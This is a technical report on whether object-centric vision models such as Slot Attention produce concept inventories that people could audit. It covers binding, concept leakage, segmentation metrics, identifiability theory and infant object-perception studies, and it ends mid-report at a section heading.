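# Do object-centric learned representations produce concept inventories humans could audit?

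## What a concept inventory is and what auditing one requires

Object-centric learning trains vision models, usually without labels, to represent a scene as a set of separate objects. Most other vision models represent it as a single block of numbers, or as a grid of numbers that doesn't explicitly mark where one object ends and the next begins. Researchers have pursued object-centric learning mainly because they hope it will produce models that need less data and cope better with new combinations of familiar things. Some also hope these models will use concepts that people can read, check and correct.

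A Vision Transformer, a common type of network for images, cuts a photograph into a grid of small patches and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each. In a photograph of a red mug half hidden behind a book, thirty patches might fall on the mug, but none of their vectors is assigned to the mug as a whole. Li, Salehi and colleagues point out in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) that any grouping into objects must lie in relations between patches, because the patch is the network's smallest unit.

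An object-centric model usually adds a step that groups the patches into slots, a fixed number of vectors each meant to represent one object. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known method, in which the slots compete for parts of the image over several rounds. If this works, one slot ends up representing the mug and another the book, but both are still vectors without labels.

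The same photograph could also become a set of named concepts, such as "mug", "red" and "behind a book". *Neural Concept Binder* (2024) describes a system that partly does this. It splits every slot into blocks, which ideally correspond to properties such as colour and shape, and replaces each block with a code. The mug becomes a short string of codes like A3 or H5, and a person can look up the examples filed under each code.

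When the book covers half of the red mug, people still see a mug, not a red fragment with a straight edge. *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (Peters and Kriegeskorte, 2021) reviews experiments in which a partly covered shape primed viewers for the complete shape and not for its visible pieces. A patch grid has no patches for the covered half of the mug, so a model has to infer anything it represents about that half.

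### Representation, binding and concept

In this literature, a representation is the set of numbers that a model computes from an input and passes to its later steps. Patch vectors, slots and codes are all representations of the same photograph.

Binding means joining features such as colour, shape and place into one object. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, use a fruit example to show why binding is a problem. A network might have one unit each for red, green, apple shapes and pear shapes. A red apple by itself activates two units and causes no confusion. A red apple beside a green pear activates all four, and so does a green apple beside a red pear. An auditor could therefore interpret every unit correctly and still not know which fruit was red.

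Greff and colleagues divide the binding problem into segregation (splitting the input into meaningful things), representation (keeping information about each thing separate) and composition (using the things to reason and predict). Slots are the simplest way to keep information separate, since each object gets its own container and all containers share one format. Binding can also fail in humans, as in Balint's syndrome, a neurological condition mentioned by Li and colleagues in which patients still perceive features but can no longer bind them.

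*Neural Concept Binder* borrows a definition of a concept as "the label of a set of things that have something in ...". This definition suits an audit because a person can examine both the label and the set. A concept inventory is then the full list of distinctions a model draws, each with the examples that fall under it.

*Neural Concept Binder* contains something close to a literal inventory. For each block, it stores pairs (*e*, *v*), where *e* is the encoding of a typical example and *v* is the code for its concept. Given a new block encoding *z*, the system finds the stored *e* closest to *z* and outputs the paired *v*. The store therefore contains every distinction the codes can express.

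Most vision models have no such store, so researchers must reconstruct an inventory from outside, for instance with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read one piece of information out of a frozen model. This adds a risk, because nothing guarantees that the extracted concepts capture the same information as the representation they came from (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, 2023).

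### This object, its properties, its kind

The mug can be described at three levels. It is a particular object, the one behind the book. It has properties, such as being red, roughly cylindrical and to the left of the lamp. It also belongs to a kind, mugs. In most photographs, a model could confuse these levels without anyone noticing, because the object, its look and its kind all occupy the same patch of the image.

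In unusual cases, a particular cannot be identified by its properties and kind. In the "tunnel effect", which Peters and Kriegeskorte describe, an object passes behind a screen and comes out with a different colour or even as a different sort of thing, and viewers may still see one object that changed. Two identical mugs on a desk share their properties and kind but are still two objects. Greff and colleagues observe that a model with one slot per category cannot represent such a desk.

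Large pretrained models have a milder form of this problem. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, trained a probe to tell whether two patches belong to the same object. The probe recognised that patches came from different objects 12 to 13 percentage points less often when the objects were of the same class. Differences in distance or size did not explain the gap. The signal that is supposed to identify individual objects therefore also carries some information about their class.

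Developmental psychologists have a more exact vocabulary for part of this. A sortal is a concept that determines where one thing ends and another begins, and whether a thing is the same one as before. According to *Infants’ Metaphysics* (Xu and Carey, 1996), adults have sortals at two levels. The general one, "bounded physical object", relies on location and movement, while more specific ones such as "dog" and "car" rely on further information. "Red" is not a sortal, because one cannot count what is red on a desk without first specifying a kind of thing to count, such as mugs.

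Machine-learning papers use the word "concept" for different things. *LinSlot* (Gandhi, Giri and colleagues, 2026) calls colour a factor and red, blue and green its concepts. *Neural Concept Binder* allows concepts of whole images (a park), of objects (a tree as against a bird) and of object properties (the bird's colour). So the claim that a model has learned "object concepts" might mean that it separates the mug from the book, that it registers red, or that it groups this mug with other mugs. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. The field's evaluation methods add to the confusion. *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2026) criticises researchers for using separate metrics to score where the objects are and what the representation encodes about them, and proposes a joint metric.

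### Five tests for an inventory

In this report, an audit is a person's systematic check of what a model's concepts are, whether the model uses them, and whether any should change. The check is of little use unless the inventory meets the five conditions below. No published standard combines them; this report groups them to organize evidence from fields that seldom cite one another. The failures in the table are invented examples.

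| Test | Requirement | A failure, with the mug |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Nothing the model uses is missing from the list. | The list has "mug" and "book", but the model also uses the wood grain of the desk. |
| Stability | The list does not change with the training run or a setting. | With five slots the mug is one entry; with nine, its handle is a separate entry. |
| Readability | People can say what each entry means. | One entry covers red mugs, some books and anything near the left edge. |
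| Reliance | The model's decisions depend on the entries as described. | The entry for "red" also carries the mug's position, and the model uses the position. |
| Correctability | Changing an entry changes behaviour as expected. | A person changes "red" to "blue" and the model still answers "red". |

Much of the evidence on coverage and reliance comes from concept bottlenecks, models that first predict which concepts are present and then compute their output from those predictions alone. In practice, the output often depends on other information too. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes designs whose final step takes both the list of concepts and a second, unrestricted representation of the same image. Anyone who reads the list sees only one of these two inputs. Designers include the second input because performance can fall substantially without it.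 They have more reason to do so when the concept list is less informative, which is a risk with object slots. Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in the Slots* that slots lose category and position information present in the dense features, the patch vectors from which the slots were made.

For slot models, the setting that matters most to stability is the number of slots, which the designer normally fixes in advance. *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (2023) distinguishes models that split objects from models that merge them. It gives the example of a tree, which could be treated as one object or as many, with each branch and leaf counted separately. No single number is correct, because the right level of detail depends on the task.

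Research on language models shows how much learned features can depend on the training run. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, repeatedly trained a tool that re-expresses a network's internal activity through a large dictionary of learned features. They used the same network and data each time, changing only the random starting point. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features, the runs shared 30%. This result doesn't directly apply to slots, and the practical damage is probably smaller than the figure suggests, since Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the recurring features carry most of the useful signal. But an auditor with only one run can't tell which features recur.

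Readability is hard to get from unlabelled training. Some methods push a model towards factors that vary independently, but many human concepts are correlated. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of "apple" and "red", which tend to occur together. Readability also depends on the reader. Marconato and colleagues point out that "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but gibberish to the patient.

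They turn this into a definition with a thought experiment. A person has a set of knobs, each of which controls one human concept, such as colour or shape, and a display of the machine's variables. The person can transfer a knob's name to a variable if the variable depends on that knob and stays fixed when the others turn, and if it moves, on average, in one direction as the knob turns. The second condition is needed because a variable could depend only on size, yet have values so scrambled that nobody could tell large from small.

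An entry can be readable and accurate but still fail on reliance. The usual cause is leakage, which is information that a concept's numbers carry beyond its stated meaning. Marconato and colleagues illustrate it with pictures of a white shape on a black background. Researchers train a model to output shape and size, using full labels for both, and freeze it. They then test whether a second model can predict from those two outputs alone whether the shape is nearer the top right corner or the bottom left. Shape and size have nothing to do with position, so the second model should do no better than chance, but it does better when leakage occurs.

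*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* states one form of this as the inequality *I*(Ĉ; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*), which means that the model's version of a concept, Ĉ, contains more information about the answer *Y* than the true concept *C* does. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) observes that this excess can be difficult to detect because it does not lower the model's score.

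Correctability requires that a person can edit the inventory and that the model then behaves as though the edit were true. The editing is easy. If *Neural Concept Binder* has produced two codes for purple, a person can merge them by replacing one with the other throughout the store. Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model will then behave accordingly, so *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares pairs of models with similar scores but different amounts of leakage, and measures how each responds when someone overwrites its concepts.

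### Three answers, and the reason for looking at infants

Researchers give three answers to the question of whether learning about objects yields such an inventory.

One view is that slots built into the model give a readable list, because each slot isolates a single object and a further step can sort its contents into properties. *Neural Concept Binder* and Gandhi and colleagues present versions of this view, and both build on the slots of Locatello and colleagues.

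Others reply that a model can find objects without slots. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a segmentation model to cut objects out of the image, then encodes each one separately. Li and colleagues find that large pretrained models already encode which patches belong to the same object.

The remaining answer is that an object is not yet a concept, since we can pick out and follow a thing without knowing what sort of thing it is. This answer draws on research into human minds, mainly Xu and Carey's work on infants and Pylyshyn's on vision. In *Visual indexes, preconceptual objects, and situated vision*, Pylyshyn (2001) argues that vision needs a direct link to things, much like the words "this" and "that", before any concept applies.

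The infant research bears on auditing because an auditor has to translate the model's concepts into human ones. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, and treat interpretability as a communication problem. Perhaps any machine concept could be described at length, but they ask the reader to imagine having no word for "house" and having to describe one every time. If a model divides the desk into a mug, a book and a lamp, the auditor already has nouns for its entries. If its unit is a handle plus the adjoining strip of book cover, each entry needs a paragraph, and a long inventory becomes unusable.

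Studies of infants show how people divide the world before they learn nouns. Carey (1994), in *Does learning a language require the child to reconceptualize the world?*, argues against Quine and Piaget that even young infants have at least one sortal, "physical object". *Infants' ability to use object kind information for object individuation* (1999) supports the hypothesis that kinds such as duck, car, cup and shoe may come later in the first year. Infants therefore seem to start by dividing the world into bounded things that hold together. Peters and Kriegeskorte quote a rough test for such things, which is to "grab some and pull" and count whatever comes with your hand as the object. A model that divided scenes this way would share with its auditors a division that people make before they learn words, but the auditors would still have to agree on what to call the properties and kinds.

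## How slot attention divides a scene into objects

Slot Attention is a module that Locatello and colleagues designed to sit on top of an ordinary image network. It sorts patch vectors into a few groups, and training shapes the sorting only through its effect on another task, usually redrawing the image. The module has no built-in notion of a physical object, whereas infants seem to begin with some notion of one.

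### The algorithm

The image network turns a picture into *N* patch vectors, written *x*ᵢ, which include each patch's position. The module then draws *K* slots, written *s*ⱼ, at random from a single bell-shaped distribution whose centre and width it learned in training. All slots come from this distribution and go through the same later computations, so no slot specialises in mugs or in the left edge of the picture. For the same reason, a user can run a trained model with more slots than it had in training.

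Each round begins by comparing every patch with every slot. Learned linear maps *k* and *q* bring both into a common space of *D* dimensions, and the module takes their dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way:

*M*ᵢⱼ = *k*(*x*ᵢ) · *q*(*s*ⱼ) / √*D*

A softmax then turns these numbers into positive shares that add up to one. It runs over the slots, separately for each patch:

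*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*M*ᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(*M*ᵢₗ), summing over all slots *l*

In Slot Attention, "competition" means only that each patch's attention shares add up to one across the slots. Every patch is therefore fully divided among the slots, and when one slot's share of a patch rises, the others' combined share falls by the same amount. In ordinary attention, each slot's shares would instead add up to one across the patches, so two slots could both concentrate on the mug while no slot attended to the book.

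The module next rescales each slot's shares so that they add up to one over the patches, and uses them to take a weighted mean of the patch vectors, after a third learned map *v*:

*w*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢⱼ / Σₗ *a*ₗⱼ, summing over all patches *l*

*u*ⱼ = Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ *v*(*x*ᵢ)

Because of the rescaling, a slot with a large region does not receive a larger update than a slot with a small one. Finally, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that learns how much of an old state to keep, combines each slot with its weighted mean:

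*s*ⱼ ← GRU(*s*ⱼ, *u*ⱼ)

Another small network can then refine the result. The new slots go back to the first step, and the original model runs three rounds.

To train the module without labels, Locatello and colleagues attach a decoder. For each slot separately, the decoder copies the slot to every position of a grid, adds the coordinates, and computes a colour picture *x̂*ⱼ and a mask *m*ⱼ that marks where the slot applies. A second softmax makes the masks add up to one at every pixel, and the output is the sum of the pictures weighted by their masks, Σⱼ *m*ⱼ*x̂*ⱼ. Training minimises the squared difference between this output and the original image.

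### A worked round

Suppose a picture has four patches, two on a red mug and two on a blue book, and each patch vector has two entries, roughly "redness" and "blueness". Slot A starts at (0.9, 0.2) and slot B at (0.4, 0.6). To keep the arithmetic short, the maps *k*, *q* and *v* leave vectors unchanged, and each slot becomes its weighted mean of the patch vectors, with no GRU.

| | Mug (3, 0) | Mug (3, 1) | Book (1, 3) | Book (0, 3) |
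|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product with A | 2.7 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Dot product with B | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Share of A | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Share of B | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Weight in A's mean | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Weight in B's mean | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

For the first mug patch, dividing the dot products by √2 gives 1.91 and 0.85. Their exponentials are 6.75 and 2.34, so A's share is 6.75 / 9.09, or 0.74. A's four shares add up to 2.11, so the patch's weight in A's mean is 0.74 / 2.11, or 0.35. The weighted means move A to about (2.2, 1.3) and B to about (1.2, 2.3).

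A is now clearly closer to red and B to blue, so the next round divides the patches more sharply. A's shares of the four patches become 0.89, 0.80, 0.20 and 0.11 in the second round, and 0.98, 0.92, 0.08 and 0.02 in the third. A small chance difference in the starting values has led the slots to divide the scene between them. If the two slots had started at the same point, every share would have stayed at one half and both slots would have ended at the average of the whole picture.

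This calculation does not refer to mugs or books. If the mug had been red on one side and blue on the other, it would have grouped the blue side with the book. *When Slots Compete* (Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues, 2026) describes Slot Attention as a learned variant of soft k-means, a standard method that groups data points around a few moving centres. What the groups correspond to depends on the patch vectors and the learned maps, and therefore on training.

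### What drives the grouping

The model is trained to reconstruct scenes from slots that can each hold only a limited description. A slot that covers one mug has to store only one colour, outline and position. If it covered half the mug and half a book instead, it would have to store two of each, and another slot would have to repeat much of the same information for the other halves. The most compact way to describe many scenes is therefore usually to split them where their contents vary separately, which in simple scenes is at the boundaries between objects.

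The same pressure gives slots to things that few people would list as objects. *More Structure, Not More Capacity* (2026) applies Slot Attention to camera images for a robot arm, compressing 196 patches into seven slots. The method treats the tabletop the same way as the cube. In one episode, the largest slot covered the table background with 122 patches, while smaller slots covered the cube and the goal marker.

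Competition also doesn't guarantee one slot per object. *When Attention Collapses* (2026) points out that slots compete for patches but not for what they explain, and shows that when signals add together, several slots can converge on the same strong component. Chatzisavvas and colleagues find a related problem in photographs, where several slots share one object. They merge the two slots whose attention maps overlap most, weighting each by the attention it holds, and repeat this until no overlap exceeds a threshold.

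### Scoring the masks

Researchers usually judge slot attention models by comparing their masks with outlines drawn by people or supplied by the program that rendered the scene, and the two main scores for this comparison measure different things.

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) considers pairs of pixels. It asks how often the model and the reference agree that two pixels belong together or apart, and corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

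ARI = (agreement − expected agreement) / (maximum agreement − expected agreement)

Random grouping scores about 0 and a perfect match scores 1, often written as 100%. Most papers use the foreground version of the score, which leaves out all pixels labeled as background in the reference. A model's mask for the mug can therefore extend across the desk without lowering the score.

Mean best overlap (mBO) starts from the reference objects. For each true mask *G*ₖ, it finds the predicted mask *P*ⱼ with the highest intersection over union, which is the area the two masks share divided by the area they cover together. It then averages over all the objects:

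mBO = (1/*K*) Σₖ maxⱼ |*G*ₖ ∩ *P*ⱼ| / |*G*ₖ ∪ *P*ⱼ|, where *K* is now the number of true masks

If a mug is the only object in a picture and fills a tenth of it, a single slot covering the whole picture gets a perfect foreground ARI but a best overlap of only 0.1. The instance version of mBO treats two dogs as two masks, while the class version treats all dogs in the picture as one. Mean intersection over union is stricter than mBO because each predicted mask can match only one true mask.

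The choice of score can greatly change a result. In experiments by Chatzisavvas and colleagues, merging slots raised foreground ARI from 32.24 to 64.11 on one set of rendered scenes. They left foreground ARI out of their main comparisons because it favours models that lump things together. *Dual-State Slot Attention* (2026) tests the scores on deliberately bad predictions. One that splits a foreground object into many pieces scored 0.455 on foreground ARI and 0.381 on mBO.

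### From rendered shapes to photographs

In 2020, Locatello and colleagues tested Slot Attention on three sets of artificial images: CLEVR (simple rendered solids), Multi-dSprites (flat coloured shapes) and Tetrominoes (three Tetris-like block figures). The foreground ARI was 98.8% on CLEVR scenes with up to six objects, 91.3% on Multi-dSprites and 99.5% on Tetrominoes. IODINE, an earlier slot model, reached 98.8%, 76.7% and 99.2%, but took about seven days to train on CLEVR, compared with one for Slot Attention. When Locatello and colleagues replaced the competition with an ordinary network that output the slots in a fixed order, the scores fell to 60.4%, 60.3% and 25.1%.

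The Tetrominoes figure excludes one of five training runs, in which the model cut the images into stripes. That run also reconstructed its training images much worse, so a person could have spotted the failure without reference masks. The model could separate objects without colour, since it still scored 98.5% on grey CLEVR images. Its score on Multi-dSprites fell to 69.4% when the shapes were white on black, which leaves no visible border between overlapping shapes.

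Locatello and colleagues also trained the module on labels to predict each object's properties, without reconstructing the image or learning from masks. The attention maps still divided CLEVR scenes into objects, with an ARI of 78.0%. Grouping can therefore arise from a task other than reconstruction. Locatello and colleagues describe the specialisation as "implicit and fully driven by the downstream task".

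These results did not carry over to photographs. In *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2022) suggest that a model trained to redraw pixels can quickly reduce its error by getting colours roughly right, without finding any objects. A real mug has highlights, shadows and a printed pattern, so its pixels may look more like the desk than like each other.

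The DINOSAUR model keeps Slot Attention but reconstructs learned features instead of pixels. A Vision Transformer, already trained on unlabelled images by a method called DINO, computes a feature vector for every patch. If *h* is the grid of these vectors and *y* is the decoder's reconstruction of it from the slots, the loss is ‖*y* − *h*‖². DINO features vary much less within an object than pixels do, so one slot can describe a whole object with little error.

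The controls show that finding objects depends on the training target. When Seitzer and colleagues fed DINO features into Slot Attention but still trained it to reconstruct pixels, the masks were stripes. When they trained a different image network from scratch and used DINO features only as the target, it found objects about as well as the pretrained one did. Targets from three other self-supervised methods gave nearly the same instance mBO on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, with all four between 27.6 and 28.1.

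The decoder also affects what is grouped into one slot. Seitzer and colleagues compared a simple decoder, which processes each slot separately, with a Transformer decoder, which reads all the slots together. On COCO, the Transformer raised instance mBO from 27.7 to 31.6 and raised class mBO more, from 30.9 to 39.7, because it tended to put related things, such as several people, into one slot. The simple decoder separated individuals better. Neither decoder is instructed to separate individuals or classes, so an auditor who saw a slot labeled "person" would have to check whether it held one person or a crowd.

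The best results have risen slowly since then. In *QASA*, Ouyang, Dong and colleagues (2026) train a model that selects slots for each image by how much of each slot's attention falls on patches where that slot is the strongest. The table compares it with DINOSAUR and SPOT, a 2024 model in which one trained copy teaches another. VOC is a set of photographs that often show a single large object. The figures for Slot Attention come from Chatzisavvas and colleagues, who took them from the SPOT paper.

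| Model | COCO, instance mBO | COCO, class mBO | VOC, instance mBO | VOC, class mBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention, redrawing pixels | 17.2 | 19.2 | 24.6 | 24.9 |
| DINOSAUR | 31.6 | 39.7 | 44.0 | 51.2 |
| SPOT | 35.0 | 44.7 | 48.3 | 55.6 |
| QASA | 36.7 | 45.5 | 49.7 | 57.9 |

*MUFASA* (Bock, Schüßler and colleagues, 2026) draws slots from several layers of the image network and reports new best results on several benchmarks. *Improved Object-Centric Diffusion Learning with Registers and Contrastive Alignment* (2026) reports gains on VOC of 3.88 points in instance mBO and 5.72 in class mBO. Models can be ranked only roughly across papers, because the same model can score differently in another set-up. For example, *Slot Attention with Re-Initialization and Self-Distillation* (Zhao, Kannala and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 28.3 for DINOSAUR on COCO with a smaller image network.

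Even at the best instance score on COCO, the overlap between an object and its best mask averages little more than a third of the area they cover together. Part of the shortfall comes from coarse masks, since DINOSAUR produces them on a 14 by 14 grid of patches and a small cup may cover only one or two. But the gap between artificial and natural scenes is too wide for the grid alone to explain. Zhao and colleagues' own model reached a foreground ARI of 80.5% on rendered scenes with rich textures and 42.7% on COCO.

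### What the scores leave out

A mask shows where a slot applies, but an inventory must also record what the slot's vector encodes. Rubinstein and colleagues object that the field's evaluations mainly test whether slots isolate individual objects, which a slot can do well even if its vector encodes the object poorly.

Ouyang and colleagues tested slot content directly by training small predictors to identify an object's class from its slot on COCO. SPOT draws better masks than DINOSAUR, but with a nonlinear predictor its slots gave the right class slightly less often (45.9% against 47.1%). With a linear predictor, SPOT did better (45.2% against 39.7%). So we can't tell from mask scores alone which model has more informative slots, and the answer depends partly on the predictor used. QASA, which had the best masks, also had the highest accuracy with both the nonlinear predictor (59.6%) and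 the linear one (57.3%).

Mask scores can also miss information that should not be in a slot. A slot vector might describe the mug but also contain some information about the book, which the decoder ignores when it draws the mug. The mask would be perfect, but any later system that used the slot could also use the information about the book. The theory of when slots recover objects formalizes this possibility.

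### When slots provably recover objects

Suppose that a few hidden factors, such as size and brightness, generate every image. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that unlabelled images alone can't ensure that a model finds those factors, however good the model is and however many images it is trained on.

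Their theorem concerns *d* > 1 independent factors *z*, with density *p*(*z*) = ∏ᵢ *p*(*z*ᵢ). It states that infinitely many invertible functions *f* give *f*(*z*) the same distribution as *z*, yet make every entry of *f*(*z*) depend on every entry of *z* (formally, ∂*f*ᵢ/∂*u*ⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all *i* and *j*).

In a simple case, size (*z*₁) and brightness (*z*₂) are independent factors that each follow a standard bell curve. The mixtures (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2 are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A generator that takes these mixtures and first converts them back into size and brightness produces the same images equally often. A learner trained only on images therefore has no basis for preferring size and brightness to the two mixtures, however much data it gets.

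The theorem rules out success for arbitrary generating processes, but not for processes with a known structure. The learner needs built-in preferences that match the world. The accompanying experiments trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets, and the random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. The researchers also couldn't pick out the good models without labels.

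In *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) supply such a structure for objects. They assume that a scene comes from *K* true slots, *z* = (*z*₁, …, *z*ₖ, …), each a vector of *M* numbers describing one object. They also assume that a smooth function *f* with a smooth inverse renders the slots into an image *x* = *f*(*z*). Because these assumptions concern the rendering, the factors need not be independent, and cups may appear mostly with tables.

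The first assumption is compositionality. Let *I*ₖ(*z*) be the set of pixels that change when slot *k* changes slightly:

*I*ₖ(*z*) = {*n* : ∂*f*ₙ/∂*z*ₖ ≠ 0}

The rendering is compositional if, for every scene *z* and every two different slots *k* and *j*,

*I*ₖ(*z*) ∩ *I*ⱼ(*z*) = ∅

Each pixel depends on at most one object. This prevents two slots from jointly generating the same object, but one slot could still generate two unrelated objects.

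The second assumption, irreducibility, excludes that case. Let *J*(*S*) be the table of derivatives that records how the pixels in a set *S* respond to small changes in the slots. The rank of *J*(*S*) counts how many independent directions of change those pixels express. The rendering is irreducible if, however one splits an object's pixels *I*ₖ(*z*) into two non-empty parts *S*₁ and *S*₂,

rank *J*(*S*₁ ∪ *S*₂) < rank *J*(*S*₁) + rank *J*(*S*₂)

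Describing the parts of a single object separately must therefore take more numbers than describing them together, because the parts share information. If one number sets the brightness of an entire mug, each half has rank 1 and the whole also has rank 1, which is less than the halves' combined rank of 2. If two unrelated numbers set the brightness of the left and right halves, the whole has rank 2, equal to the combined rank, so the halves are two objects by this criterion.

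Brady and colleagues say that a model recovers the true slots if each true slot *z*ₖ has its own learned slot *ẑ*ⱼ, in any order, with *ẑ*ⱼ = *h*ₖ(*z*ₖ) for some smooth, invertible function *h*ₖ. They prove that a model recovers the slots if the true rendering is compositional and irreducible, the model is smoothly invertible, and its decoder is compositional.

The proof works by counting capacity. Suppose a learned slot draws pixels of both the mug and the book. If it holds everything needed for those pixels, it uses capacity on two objects, and because parts of an object share information, other slots must repeat some of that information. The slots then run out of capacity before they encode the whole scene, which contradicts invertibility. If the slot instead leaves some of the information to another slot, one pixel depends on two learned slots, which contradicts compositionality. The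 argument holds only if the learned slots have the same total number of dimensions as the true ones.

To test the theorem, Brady and colleagues needed a measure of how far a decoder departs from compositionality. For each pixel *n* and each pair of slots, they multiply the pixel's sensitivities to the two slots, and then add up the products:

*C* = Σₙ Σₖ Σⱼ₍ⱼ>ₖ₎ ‖∂*f*ₙ/∂*z*ₖ‖ ‖∂*f*ₙ/∂*z*ⱼ‖

*C* is zero exactly when no pixel depends on more than one slot. Of 180 models trained on artificial data built to satisfy the assumptions, those that reduced both *C* and the reconstruction error recovered the true slots well. Three existing kinds of model, including Slot Attention, were then trained on images of two to four simple shapes. Recovery again tended to improve as the two quantities fell, although none of these models optimises *C* directly.

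Those models did not meet the condition on dimensions, however, because each shape had five properties while each slot had sixteen numbers. Brady and colleagues found that slots also contained information about other objects, like the hidden trace of the book in the mug's slot. The decoder presumably ignored this information. An auditor therefore has a reason to test slot vectors as well as look at masks.

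The assumptions are also strict for real images. A reflection, a glass vase, or the edge where a book covers a mug can make one pixel depend on two objects. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) extends the results by giving conditions under which a model that recovers slots in training also recovers them in new combinations of objects. *Interaction Asymmetry* (2024) proposes a principle that unifies several earlier results.

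Even where the theorem applies, it does not guarantee that the entries in a slot correspond to separate properties. The function *h*ₖ can be any smooth, invertible scrambling, so a slot might contain everything about the mug and still have no entry that means "red". The 2018 theorem shows why more unlabelled images alone would not fix this. Recovering readable properties as well as objects requires further assumptions or some labels.

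The recovered objects also need not be the ones people would name. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) distinguishes representations that agree across training runs from representations that match an unobserved truth. Brady and colleagues prove a match to the truth, but they define that truth as the process they assume produced the data. They acknowledge that researchers have no agreed definition of an object. They relate their own definition to Spelke objects, which are bounded things whose parts move together when pushed, because parts that share a position share information.

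The two definitions can still give different results. If a mug casts a shadow on a plain white desk that never changes, moving the mug also moves the shadow, so the pixels of both depend on the mug's position. The mug and shadow fail the test for two separate objects because they share information. A model that met every condition of the theorem would put both in one slot, which would correctly reflect the process that made the image, but a person asked to list what is on the desk would leave out the shadow.

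## What infants expect of objects

The Spelke object is named after the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, whose experiments since the 1980s have examined how babies divide a scene before they can name anything in it. Because babies can't report what they see and only begin to reach for things at about four months, researchers measure how long babies look.

### The looking-time method

In a typical experiment, a baby sits in front of a small stage and sees the same display again and again. Observers who cannot see the stage hold down a button for as long as the baby is looking. The baby usually looks for less time at each showing, a decline psychologists call habituation. Researchers commonly count a baby as habituated once three showings in a row attract at most half as much looking as the first three did. The experimenter then changes the display. Babies usually look longer again, and they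 look longest at displays that adults judge most different from the old one.

In some experiments, researchers use looking time only to measure which of two new displays a baby treats as more like the old one. Violation-of-expectation experiments, which other researchers have since adapted for video models, require a stronger inference. They compare a possible event with an impossible one, and researchers interpret a longer look at the impossible event as surprise. But a baby might also look longer because an event contains more movement or is more familiar, so these experiments depend heavily on their control groups.

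### A rod behind a block

Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, tested whether four-month-olds perceive a partly hidden object as a single object. In the first experiment, 16 infants watched a black rod slide from side to side behind a wooden block that always hid its middle. After habituation, the experimenters removed the block and alternately showed the infants a complete rod and a rod with a gap in the middle. Infants who had perceived a single rod should find the complete one familiar and look longer at the broken one, while those who had perceived two separate pieces should look longer at the complete one.

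The table gives results from five of the experiments. Each row is a group of 16 infants. The numbers are how many seconds longer the infants looked at the first showing of each test display than at the last habituation showing.

| What the infants saw first | Complete object | Broken object |
|---|---|---|
| Rod moves behind a still block | 0.6 | 32.2 |
| Top of rod moves, bottom stays still | 8.2 | 7.9 |
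| Rod and block both still | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Triangle and block both still | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Rod and block move together | 9.9 | 11.7 |
| Block moves in front of a still rod | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Black rod and red speckled shape move together behind a still block | 5.4 | 19.6 |

When the rod moved by itself, the infants apparently saw one rod. They also apparently saw the black rod and the red shape as one object, although the two differed in colour, texture and outline, and their edges didn't line up. When nothing moved, a uniform colour, straight alignment and even the simple shape of a triangle made no difference.

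Kellman and Spelke tested whether the results with still objects arose because the infants looked only at the block. They showed another group the still rod and block, followed by a complete rod and two short pieces with a gap wider than the hidden area. These infants looked longer at the pieces, so they had noticed the rod and hadn't assumed that it ended at the block's edge. They seem to have had no definite impression of the hidden part, much as adults have none of what is behind their heads.

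The effect of motion was large but brief. In the first experiment it came mainly from the first pair of test displays and was absent from the second.

A slot model trained on single photographs has no motion to use, so it must group patches by appearance and position. These infants, by contrast, could see differences in appearance but did not use them to find objects. *Principles of Object Perception* (Spelke, 1990) reviews evidence that young infants detect colour differences, symmetry and aligned edges well before they use them to divide a scene. Between five and seven months, they seem to start using aligned edges and matching colours to join the parts of a still object.

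Spelke also describes experiments on what sort of motion matters. In one, four-month-olds sat in a chair that swung back and forth. When the rod stood still, the infants' own movement shifted its image across their field of view, and they showed no preference between the complete and broken rods. When the rod moved with the chair, which cancelled that image motion, they treated it as one rod. The infants were therefore responding to motion in the world rather than in the image.

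In the other experiment, four-month-olds held two rings under a cloth, one in each hand. Some infants could move the rings only together, and afterwards they looked longer at a display of two separate rings, as if they had felt a single object. Infants who could move each ring independently looked longer at a display of connected rings. Common motion thus had the same effect in touch as in vision.

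### The rotating screen

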